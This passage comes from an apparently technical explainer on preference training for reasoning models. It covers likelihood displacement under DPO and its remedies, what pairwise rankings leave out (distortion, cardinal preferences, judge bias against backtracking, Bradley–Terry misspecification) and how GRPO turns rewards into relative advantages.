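When training makes the chosen traces less likely, answer accuracy on held-out problems shows whether the change is harmful. If accuracy rises, the model is probably shifting probability to other correct solutions. If accuracy also falls, training should stop or change. For problems where the steps matter too, someone should also read a sample of the new traces.

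Measuring trace length and repetition can reveal damage that accuracy alone does not show. Squeezing raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, so the model can keep repeating common phrases. One of Ren and Sutherland's chat models repeatedly thanked the user. A simple check is to count the traces that contain the same ten-word sequence at least three times and the traces that reach the length limit without an answer.

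### Adding the ordinary likelihood loss

The most thoroughly tested remedy for reasoning traces is to add an SFT term for the chosen trace, as Pang and colleagues did:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log p(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

For a 100-token trace with α = 1, a fall of 5 in log-probability now adds 0.05 to the loss, while a rise of 2 takes away 0.02. The two cases from the start of this section therefore no longer have the same loss. Pang and colleagues compared the methods after one round of training with Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

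| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen traces | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the chosen traces, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

The added term helped on all three tests, and running SFT first did not give the same benefit. On GSM8K, the chosen traces became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the term, which fits the idea that displacement caused the poor result. The MATH result is harder to explain by displacement, because the chosen traces hardly changed in probability under plain DPO, yet the term still added 5.3 points. SFT alone achieved most of that gain, so the model may have benefited from imitating correct solutions.

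Imitation is also the term's main drawback, because the model learns to reproduce everything in the chosen trace, including false steps that happen to lead to the right answer. The term could do harm when the chosen traces come from a weaker model. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, SFT on such traces made the model worse, but preference training improved it.

The right value of α probably depends on trace length. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO pushes the trace's total log-probability with a weight of 0.05. The added term has a weight of 0.01 for a 100-token trace but only 0.0005 for a 2,000-token one, so α = 1 may be too weak for long traces. The term also doesn't prevent all damage. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a similar term kept the chosen responses' probability steady, but the model got worse at tasks outside the training target.

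### Penalising only a fall

Pal and colleagues' own remedy, DPO-Positive, acts only when the chosen trace becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. If $R_w$ is the change in its log-probability, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \lambda\beta \max(0, -R_w)\big)$$

With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, a fall of 5 in the chosen trace's log-probability gives a penalty of 2.5, which reduces the margin from 0.5 to −2 and raises the loss from 0.474 to 2.13. If the chosen trace has gained probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in DPO.

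DPO-Positive's penalty involves less imitation than the SFT term, so it seems a better fit for chosen traces that are useful only in comparison. The developers of Bielik 11B v2, a Polish language model, adopted it and wrote in their technical report (2025) that it helps most when the two responses are nearly identical. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) objects that the penalty is substantial only after the chosen trace's probability has fallen severely. With the settings above, halving that probability adds a penalty of just 0.35. DPO-Positive also requires developers to tune λ, and it penalises harmless and harmful displacement equally.

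### Weakening the push against the rejected trace

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected trace's term by a factor *f* between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta R_w - f\beta R_l\big)$$

With *f* = 0.75, the margin is 0.425 when the log-probabilities change by +2 and −3, but only 0.25 when they change by −5 and −10. The paper proves that, for one small step, the effects on the chosen response's probability and on the margin are both proportional to 1 − *f*. When the two responses are similar, a smaller *f* usually protects the chosen response's probability better but separates the two responses less. Yang and colleagues recommend values close to 1.

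Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, reduces the downward push only on rejected responses that are already very unlikely. They compared it with several other remedies by training Pythia-410M on 5,000 chat pairs. The table shows changes in log-probability.

| Method | Gap | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
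| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Cal-DPO, which pulls the log-ratios towards fixed targets, and Gate-DPO both prevented the fall, but they left a much smaller gap. DPO-Shift and SFT on both responses hardly helped in this test. Ren and Sutherland proposed SFT on both responses to make rejected responses less unlikely before DPO starts, and it seemed to help in their own experiment. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the ordinary DPO model's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time.

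Gate-DPO's default settings may not suit reasoning traces. The main version halves the push when the rejected response's tokens have an average probability (a geometric mean) of 10%. If a 200-token trace starts with an average of 90%, its log-probability would have to fall from about −21 to −460 before the push was halved. Developers would therefore need a much higher threshold, or the other version of the gate, which is based on the least likely tokens.

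### Replacing the KL penalty

Pipano and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the KL penalty used to derive DPO. That penalty covers every possible response, but they show that the same DPO loss follows from a penalty that covers only the responses in the data. Each response then contributes an amount proportional to *t* log *t*, where *t* is its probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. This amount is smallest at *t* = 1/*e*, when the response has about 37% of its probability under the reference model, so the penalty pushes training to make responses in the data less likely.

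Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses (log *t*)²/2, which is lowest when the probability doesn't change. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t_w}{t_w} - \beta\,\frac{\log t_l}{t_l}\right)$$

Dividing by *t* greatly increases the effect of any fall in log-probability on the margin. With β = 0.01, if the rejected trace's log-probability falls by 5 and the chosen trace's stays the same, the margin is 7.4, compared with 0.05 under DPO. The gradient therefore fades before the rejected trace's log-probability has fallen very far.

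Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to summarise forum posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model. After one pass over the data, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries 51.8% of the time and the SquaredPO model's 50.8%. After four passes, it preferred the DPO model's summaries only 34.7% of the time and the SquaredPO model's 51.0%. SquaredPO still made the chosen responses less likely, but by much less than DPO did. SquaredPO clearly prevented damage from long training, but neither method improved much on the starting model, so it is hard to know whether SquaredPO would help a model learn to reason. Stopping DPO after one pass worked just as well here.

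### Removing similar pairs

Developers can also keep the loss unchanged and drop the pairs that cause the most displacement. Razin and colleagues tried this when training Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and DPO on the full set reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

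The main drawback of filtering is that it discards pairs, since computing the scores takes only one pass through the data and no training. For reasoning, the discarded pairs may include some of the most informative ones, such as step comparisons. Filtering makes more sense when there are plenty of pairs and many of them differ only in wording.

### Choosing a remedy

The SFT term is the best first choice when the chosen traces are correct solutions from the current model, because it has the strongest evidence on mathematics. If the chosen traces are weaker than what the model can already write, DPO-Positive or a smaller penalty on the rejected trace avoids teaching the model to imitate them. Shorter training is worth trying in either case.

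Switching to reinforcement learning may not solve the problem. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes a similar effect in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rewards each attempt relative to others at the same question. Some correct attempts became only slightly more likely, or even less likely, because of particular tokens in the wrong attempts. Reducing the influence of those tokens improved the models' results in mathematics.

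## What a ranking leaves out

The remedies for likelihood displacement stop training from making the better trace less likely, but they don't add information to the pairs. The label "A over C" gives only the order of the two traces. It doesn't show whether either trace is good, how far the model should go in the better direction, or how much the difference matters. Some of these gaps are harmless, and developers can fill others by collecting different comparisons. Not knowing how much each difference matters is the hardest gap to deal with, because a model that can't improve on every problem has to trade some problems off against others.

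### Whether either trace is good

Both answers in the jacket problem are wrong, but the label "C over D" doesn't show this. As the derivation of DPO showed, adding the same constant to the rewards of all traces for one problem doesn't change how they compare.

This loss doesn't matter for choosing between models. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for a problem never changes which model is best. A model's probabilities for all possible traces add up to 1, so adding five points to every trace's reward raises every model's average on that problem by five points. Multiplying the rewards can change which model is best unless the factor is the same for every problem, because doubling the rewards for one problem makes that problem count twice as much.

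The absolute level of the scores matters when developers use them for something other than training, such as showing users only traces that are probably correct or dropping problems on which every attempt is bad. One way to recover that level is to include a fixed response, such as "I can't solve this", in the comparisons. If judges prefer this response to a trace, the trace is worse than no answer, and developers can use the same response as a reference point on every problem.

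### Where to stop

A pair shows a direction but not a destination. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with a feature that a program can count, the number of bold section headings in a response. When they asked Llama 3.2 3B to include bold sections, it wrote 5.9 on average. They then had the same model write responses with exact numbers of sections, which gave them 16,384 training examples, and trained it in several ways:

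| Training | Average number of sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over another 3 | 6.1 |

A model trained to prefer responses with three sections over responses with two turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference had the opposite effect, and training on equal pairs had almost no effect, so the change came from which response was preferred.

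Training on reference solutions can overshoot too, even though each solution contains a definite number of headings. SFT on examples with two or three sections brought the model close to those numbers, but SFT on examples with nine raised the average to 24.6. The 81.1 average may be unusually high. The researchers defined a better response as one with more sections and chose the training settings on held-out prompts, so they may have picked the settings with the largest overshoot.

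Comparisons of reasoning traces may not show how much of a feature is too much. For example, if traces in which the model checks its work once usually beat traces with no checks, and no pair includes a trace with ten, the data doesn't show that ten checks are too many. The problem is smaller for correctness, since an answer that gives the right total, such as 44, can't be too correct.

Comparisons can show where adding more of something stops helping if they include traces on both sides of that point. Suppose quality rises with the number of sections to a single peak and then falls. The labels "three sections over two" and "six over twelve" then imply that the best number is between three and eleven, and further pairs can narrow the range. Training in rounds can produce such pairs without planning, because a judge who sees a response with 81 headings will probably reject it. This fails if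 the judge prefers the excess, as some judges prefer longer responses.

### How much better

Suppose model 1 corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model 2 has slightly better style on two others. Model 2 wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, model 1 is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum use this example to introduce the result that no training method that uses only rankings can always find the best available model.

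The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another cares more about the second, so they want different models. But they agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they would label every pair identically. A method that uses only these labels must give both developers the same model, so one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the two developers would label those the same way.

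The result holds only if no other models are available. If training could produce a model that gave the better response to both prompts, both developers would want it, and rankings would be enough to find it. The sizes of the preferences therefore matter only when improving on one prompt means doing worse on another. To show that this happens, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during DPO training and found that the loss was higher at the end than at the start for 27% of the prompts. This is weak evidence of an unavoidable trade-off, since the loss on a held-out pair can also rise because the label is wrong or the model generalised badly.

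### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured the size of preferences directly by asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 labels for pairs from two chat datasets, and divided each person's amounts by the spread of that person's amounts to put everyone on a similar scale. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the question was about common data structures and the worse response was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both responses explained "nuclear family" accurately and one was a little more formal.

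The labellers said that stating an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. That figure is anecdotal, but it is close to the 9% of extra time that marking passages took in the study of long answers. No one paid the stated amounts, so the labels record what people said they would pay.

The researchers trained on the amounts with a method they call cardinal DPO (CDPO). If *m* is the DPO margin and *w* is the stated amount, the loss for a pair is

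$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = (m - w)^2$$

With β = 0.1, the target gap between the two log-ratios is 5 for an amount of 0.5 and 20 for an amount of 2. CDPO therefore gives each pair its own stopping point for the gap, while IPO, which has the same squared form, gives every pair the same target. Neither method's target limits the number of headings.

The first of three experiments tested whether the amounts predict which model people want. The two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge them as wholes as well as prompt by prompt. Training adjusted one number, the mix of the two models. CDPO favoured the model that the labeller preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The methods favoured different models in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. A tie counted as right for both, so these figures imply 12 ties, 32 cases where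 only CDPO was right and 4 where only DPO was. This is good evidence that people can state amounts consistently enough to be useful, at least across three prompts.

In the second experiment, a reward model served as the judge. DPO learned from the sign of each score difference, while CDPO learned from its size. Mistral 7B improved about 50% more with CDPO than with DPO, and 2,000 steps of CDPO improved it more than 14,000 steps of DPO. But the labels had no noise and the same reward model graded the results, so the experiment shows how much CDPO could help if the score differences were exact.

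The third experiment used the human labels:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, weighted by importance according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred response, substantive differences | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
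| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the pairs that people valued more and worse on style, as the theory predicts, but the gains are small and the table has no error bars. Across all pairs, both models were close to chance. The Arena-Hard gain is 55% in relative terms but only 2.1 percentage points. None of the three experiments focused on reasoning traces, so they support collecting the sizes of preferences in a trial more than replacing rankings.

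### Strategies that are rarely the best

Because a ranking leaves out how much better one trace is than another, it can also obscure a strategy that works fairly well on every problem but is seldom the best. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example with three problems and three strategies, in which the model can't tell the problems apart and has to use one strategy for all of them. The table uses one possible set of values, and the strategy names are only illustrative.

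| | Direct | Careful | Unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on problem 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Utility on problem 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Utility on problem 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total utility | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Borda points | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives each strategy one point for every rival it beats on a problem. Direct gets two points on each of the first two problems and none on the third, for a total of 4. Careful gets one point on every problem, for a total of 3. Direct wins, although careful has the higher total utility, 2.3 against 2. Earlier work cited by Zhao and colleagues shows that standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count in this kind of situation.

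Counting the same rankings differently wouldn't solve the problem. If the careful strategy had a utility of 0.1 on problem 3 instead of 0.5, every ranking would stay the same, but the strategy's total utility would fall to 1.9 and the direct strategy would be the best choice. The rankings fit both cases, so they can't show which strategy to use.

The difficulty disappears if the model can recognise problem 3. Rankings alone can then teach it to use the direct strategy on the first two problems and the unusual one on the third, for a total of 3. In practice, the harm from leaving out sizes therefore depends on how well a model can tell in advance which approach a problem needs.

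### How bad the loss can get

Voting researchers call this kind of loss distortion. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes an election in which most voters are nearly indifferent and the others feel strongly. Suppose 51 voters slightly prefer *a* to *b* but value each at about 0.5, while 49 value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. The majority elects *a*, although the total value voters place on *a* is about 25.5 and the total for *b* is about 74.5. The distortion is the ratio of the two totals, about 2.9.

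Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to training, with problems as the voters and strategies as the candidates. They assume that a language model acquires *K* strategies in pretraining and that later training only teaches it which to use for which problem. The model can sort problems into a limited number of types, and there are far more problems than types or strategies. Under these assumptions, they prove that for any pretrained model and any method that learns only from rankings, some set of utilities exists for which

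$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best attainable model}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}} \;\geq\; c\,\sqrt{K}$$

where *c* is a fixed constant. The bound holds even if the rankings are free of errors, unlimited in number and collected during training. It also holds if the utilities of all strategies lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each problem.

An idealised case with 100 strategies shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the problems fall into ten equal groups that the model can't tell apart, and a different strategy ranks first in each group. Whatever mix of strategies the model learns, it must use at least one of these ten, call it S, no more than 10% of the time. Now suppose the group where S ranks first gets a utility of 1 from S and 0 from anything else, while the other groups get about 0.01 from every strategy. These utilities can leave the rankings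 unchanged. The trained model's average utility is then at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, whereas always using S would give 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, almost six times as much.

A second theorem allows noisy labels. If a judge prefers one trace to another with probability $u_1/(u_1 + u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their utilities, the lower bound grows in proportion to *K* instead of its square root, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound is larger because the utilities, though still between 0 and 1, no longer have to add up to the same total for each problem. Utilities of 1 and 0.25 produce an 80% preference, but so do utilities of 0.1 and 0.025, so the noisy labels show the ratio of the two utilities but not that the first problem matters ten times as much.

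### Judges and backtracking

Zhao and colleagues suspect that backtracking is a strategy like the careful one in the example. Rechecking a step adds text that is useless on most problems but prevents a mistake on a few. They had a model classify the backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's traces on ten problems, and it labeled the vast majority unnecessary. A model that can't predict when a check is needed has to check often or hardly at all.

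They also tested whether reasoning models cope better than ordinary models with damaged traces, such as traces with the word "not" inserted every 100 tokens. On 25 problems, this reduced the accuracy of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from 40% to 28%, while a reasoning model of the same size stayed at 56%. Inserting "\*MEOW\*" instead lowered each model's accuracy by 12 points, so the reasoning model wasn't always more robust. The two models also differ in ways other than how often they backtrack.

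To test how judges treat backtracking, the researchers started with 50 questions from MATH and 50 from LiveBench, a general test set. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each question ten times. From the correct answers, they paired one that backtracked with one that didn't and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them. They took the "detailed" instructions in the table from an earlier RLHF project, and for the "short" ones they just asked which solution was better.

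| Comparison | Instructions | Direct trace preferred, LiveBench | Direct trace preferred, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Detailed | 52% | 78% |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Short | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest of each kind | Detailed | 56% | 72% |
| Shortest of each kind | Short | 70% | 78% |
| With a reasoning model as judge | Detailed | 74% | 72% |
| With a reasoning model as judge | Short | 78% | 78% |

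The judge preferred the direct trace in every row. The first two rows exaggerate the effect because they compare the shortest direct trace with the longest one that backtracks. The next two rows compare traces closer in length, and the judge still preferred the direct one, though only weakly on LiveBench with the detailed instructions.

The evidence is thin, however. Many questions had no suitable pair, and judging by the percentages, the test used only about 27 pairs from LiveBench and 18 from MATH. Two models from the same family judged the pairs in place of human labellers. Every trace also reached the right answer, so the test left out the main benefit of backtracking, which is helping a model reach that answer.

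An invented example shows that the preference could still do damage in ordinary data. Suppose careful traces are right 80% of the time and direct ones 70%, independently of each other. The judge always picks a right answer over a wrong one, and picks the direct trace in 78% of the remaining pairs:

| Answers | Share of pairs | Direct trace wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the careful trace is right | 24% | 0% |
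| Only the direct trace is right | 14% | 14% |
| Both are right or both are wrong | 62% | 48% |

Traces from the direct strategy win 62% of comparisons, although the careful strategy is ten points more accurate. Training on these labels would discourage the careful strategy. It would also reward traces that look clean, which may make the traces a poorer record of how the model reached its answer.

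### When noise reveals size

The proofs that assume error-free labels leave out information that disagreement between judges may provide. If judges' choices are partly random, a split vote suggests a small difference in score between two traces, and a unanimous vote suggests a large one. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, each split corresponds to one score difference, so enough noisy comparisons can recover the sizes of the differences.

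The three-strategy example shows how much this can help. Suppose each strategy's score in the formula is its utility multiplied by *b*, which measures how reliable the judge is (and is unrelated to DPO's β). The table shows the average Borda points for several values of *b*.

| *b* | Direct preferred to careful on problem 1 | Direct | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 3.31 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 73% | 3.47 | 3.54 |
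| 20 | 88% | 3.76 | 3.24 |
| No noise | 100% | 4 | 3 |

With *b* = 5, the careful strategy wins, as it should. The judge is often wrong about its narrow losses on problems 1 and 2 but usually right about the larger differences, so the careful strategy loses fewer points on those two problems. With *b* = 20, the judge is more accurate, but the wrong strategy wins the count.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove a general guarantee of this kind. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, there are very many voters and their rankings follow the matching noise model, the distortion of the Borda count is at most

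$$b\,\frac{1 + e^{-b}}{1 - e^{-b}}$$

This bound is about 5.1 for *b* = 5 and 20 for *b* = 20, regardless of the number of candidates. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gave an earlier bound that grows with the square of *b* and allows a factor of 100 for *b* = 20. The guarantee weakens as the noise falls, and without noise the Borda count has no finite bound. Counting only first places can make the distortion grow exponentially with *b* until the number of candidates limits it, which is a reason to record more than the best of several attempts.

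A reward model can estimate how a vote would split from one label per pair by combining labels from similar pairs. Alipour and Goyal similarly need only one ranking from each voter, as long as there are many voters. Whitfill and Slocum therefore go too far when they object that most datasets can't reveal the split because they contain only one label per pair.

A more serious problem is that noise may not depend on how much a difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice, so the votes look the same in both cases. With long proofs, judges may split evenly because an error is hard to find, even if it invalidates the whole argument. Zhao and colleagues add that developers would have to know the exact relation between noise and utility in advance. Their second theorem shows what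 can happen when that relation has a different form from the one developers assumed.

### How much the worst case matters

The lower bounds show that a bad set of utilities always exists, but they don't show that mathematics or programming has one. The factor of almost six arose only because the important group was the one whose favourite strategy the trained model neglected. Many real preference datasets also reward correctness, which most developers want. Preference training has improved reasoning in several of the experiments described earlier.

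*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) argues that RLHF can violate basic principles from voting theory, but that real alignment tasks often meet the conditions under which it respects them, which could explain why it works well. The paper also proposes a small change to reward-model training that guarantees majority or Condorcet consistency, meaning that a response that beats every rival in a majority of comparisons comes first. This change would not help in the three-strategy example. Direct beats each of the other strategies on two of the three problems, so a method that respects majorities would also choose it over careful, even if that doesn't maximise total utility.

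### Ties and a few scores

Zhao and colleagues suggest telling judges to call a tie unless one trace is clearly better. In the invented backtracking example, judges who ignored style would call a tie when both answers were right or both were wrong. Only 38% of the pairs would remain, and the careful trace would win 63% of those. Pang and colleagues' pairing rule has the same effect, since it only matches correct attempts with incorrect ones. Ties work best when success is close to all-or-nothing, so they would not help much with a research report, whose quality varies by degree.

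Developers can also tell judges not to penalise backtracking, but this requires knowing in advance which strategies deserve protection.

Adding a small number of scores to the rankings is a more general solution. Zhao and colleagues cite Acceptable Range Voting, a method that combines rankings with requests for exact utilities and keeps the distortion below a fixed constant for any number of candidates. The number of requests grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 only quadruples it. The original result requires every voter to answer these requests, which here would mean making them for every problem. It also applies to ordinary elections, which choose one winner for all voters. The result therefore supports mixing scores with rankings but doesn't show how many scores a training set needs.

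Even rough information about the strength of preferences can be valuable. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) studies elections in which voters and candidates are points in space and voters prefer closer candidates. Knowing exactly how strongly each voter prefers one candidate to another limits the distortion to 2, compared with 4.236 for a method that uses only rankings. The paper also finds that knowing how many voters feel strongly can be more useful than knowing everyone's order of preference. For traces, the equivalent might be a box that judges tick when one trace is much better. Strengths still don't guarantee the best choice, because different voters' strengths aren't on a common scale.

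### When Bradley–Terry is the wrong model

Recovering sizes from noise depends on the Bradley–Terry formula being right. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that when the formula is wrong, training with enough data finds the Bradley–Terry scores whose predictions come closest to the judges' actual preferences, averaged over the pairs in the dataset.

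Suppose judges prefer the first of three traces to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with a probability of 70%. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are equal and predict 50% for every pair. More data can't remove this error of 20 percentage points. If judges rarely compare the third trace with the first, however, the best-fitting scores put the first trace highest and the third lowest. The scores therefore depend on which pairs the developers collected as well as on the judges' preferences.

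Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 16 items. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preferences was 2.8 percentage points when the formula was right and 6.6 when it was wrong. The learned scores moved towards the same values in both cases, so the scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

The formula is right if the chosen and rejected traces for each problem are drawn independently of each other. Taking the chosen trace from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model meets this condition. The score of a trace *y* for a problem *x* is then

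$$s(x,y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the two probabilities are those of the larger and the smaller model. This score measures which model was more likely to write the trace, which isn't the same as quality. In the earlier example, the larger model boxed its answer in 90% of traces and the smaller one in 30%. If the box is unrelated to everything else in the trace, having one adds log 3 = 1.1 to the score and leaving it out subtracts 1.9, whether or not the answer is correct. A perfect Bradley–Terry fit can therefore still reward the wrong thing.

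Pairs in which one trace is an edited copy of the other violate the independence condition, and Pukdee and colleagues treat them as a warning sign. Lahlou and colleagues' pairs with random digits are an example. The formula can still hold for such pairs, and training on them improved accuracy, so the warning is a reason to check the learned scores on other comparisons before relying on the size of those scores.

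## What to do when scores or checkable answers exist

Scores and reference answers contain more information than a ranking, but some training methods discard the extra information. Suppose three attempts at a problem score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. SFT on the best attempt ignores the other two. Preference pairs preserve the order of the attempts but not how far apart the scores are. A reward model can learn the scores or only the differences between them. Reinforcement learning can use the scores as rewards while the model keeps making new attempts.

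### Absolute scores or differences

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare two ways of fitting a reward model *f* to scores. Absolute regression predicts each score *r* directly. Difference regression predicts the gap between two scores for the same problem. The losses are

$$\big(f(x,y_1) - r_1\big)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big(f(x,y_1) - f(x,y_2) - (r_1 - r_2)\big)^2$$

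Unlike a DPO pair, difference regression keeps the size of each gap. It loses only what raises or lowers all the scores for a problem equally, such as the problem's difficulty. Here is an invented example with two problems, in which some traces check their work:

| Problem | Without a check | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Three traces, each scoring 8 | One trace, scoring 9 |
| Hard | One trace, scoring 3 | Three traces, each scoring 4 |

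Checking adds one point on each problem. But traces with a check average 5.25 and traces without one average 6.75, because most of the checking happens on the hard problem. A reward model whose only input is whether a trace contains a check would learn from absolute scores that checking lowers the score by 1.5 points. From score differences within each problem, it would learn the correct effect, a gain of one point.

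Differences can also make the estimate noisier. Suppose the two problems are equally hard and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Absolute regression compares all four traces with a check to all four without one, which gives a standard error of 0.71. Difference regression compares traces only within each problem, one against three, which gives 0.82. If every trace for one problem had a check and no trace for the other did, difference regression could not estimate the effect of checking, while absolute regression would work as well as before.

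Lee and colleagues prove that the same trade-off exists for linear reward models, where neither method is always better. They also simulate it with 200 problems and eight scored samples per problem. Only 2% of the samples had the less common value of the feature that mattered, so the feature rarely varied within a problem. The table shows how much higher the regret was for absolute regression, where regret is the reward lost by choosing the option the reward model scores highest instead of the best one.

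| Size of the disturbance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra regret of absolute regression | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |

Without a disturbance to cancel, absolute regression won narrowly in all eight versions of the simulation, but with a large disturbance it lost by far more. Differences therefore look like the safer choice, unless the data contain no useful contrasts. When the researchers removed the 2%, absolute regression won by 0.839 without a disturbance and still won with the largest one.

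The researchers also tested real responses. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, some from GSM8K and MATH, and three existing reward models scored the responses. The researchers fitted simple linear scorers to 800 prompts and used them to pick a response to each of the other 200. With 512 scored responses per prompt, difference regression reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% under the three reward models. It was reliably better under all three only with at least 64 responses per prompt, about twice as many as Pang and colleagues sampled. A large reward model that reads the problem may also learn its difficulty, which would leave less for difference regression to cancel.

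A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix uses a task closer to reasoning. The researchers took 1,000 problems from American mathematics competitions and estimated the value of each candidate step from a tree search. They trained one scorer on the values and another on pairs made from them, as in *rStar-Math*, and used each to guide a new search on 100 test problems. With a linear scorer, training on pairs gave 16 correct answers and training on values gave 15. With a small neural network, the counts were 13 and 10. Differences this small from a single search run don't show which method is better.

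Fitting every score difference between traces for the same problem is equivalent to subtracting the problem's average from both the scores and the predictions, then fitting the predictions to the scores. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, subtracts an average in the same way.

### How GRPO makes rewards relative

GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and rewards each one. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

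$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If one attempt out of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43 = −0.58.

| Correct attempts out of 4 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
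|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

If all four attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all four are right. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until it has enough groups with mixed results. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), this takes about three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms use.

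With rewards of 0 and 1, Li and colleagues show that GRPO's objective for one problem is

$$\sigma\,\big(\bar\rho_{\text{right}} - \bar\rho_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where ρ is an attempt's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and the bars are averages. GRPO also clips these ratios to keep any one update small. Since the difference between two averages is also the average difference over all right–wrong pairs, GRPO in effect compares every correct attempt with every wrong one. These are the same pairs that an answer check would supply to DPO, so in the jacket problem GRPO also can't learn that A's steps are better than B's.

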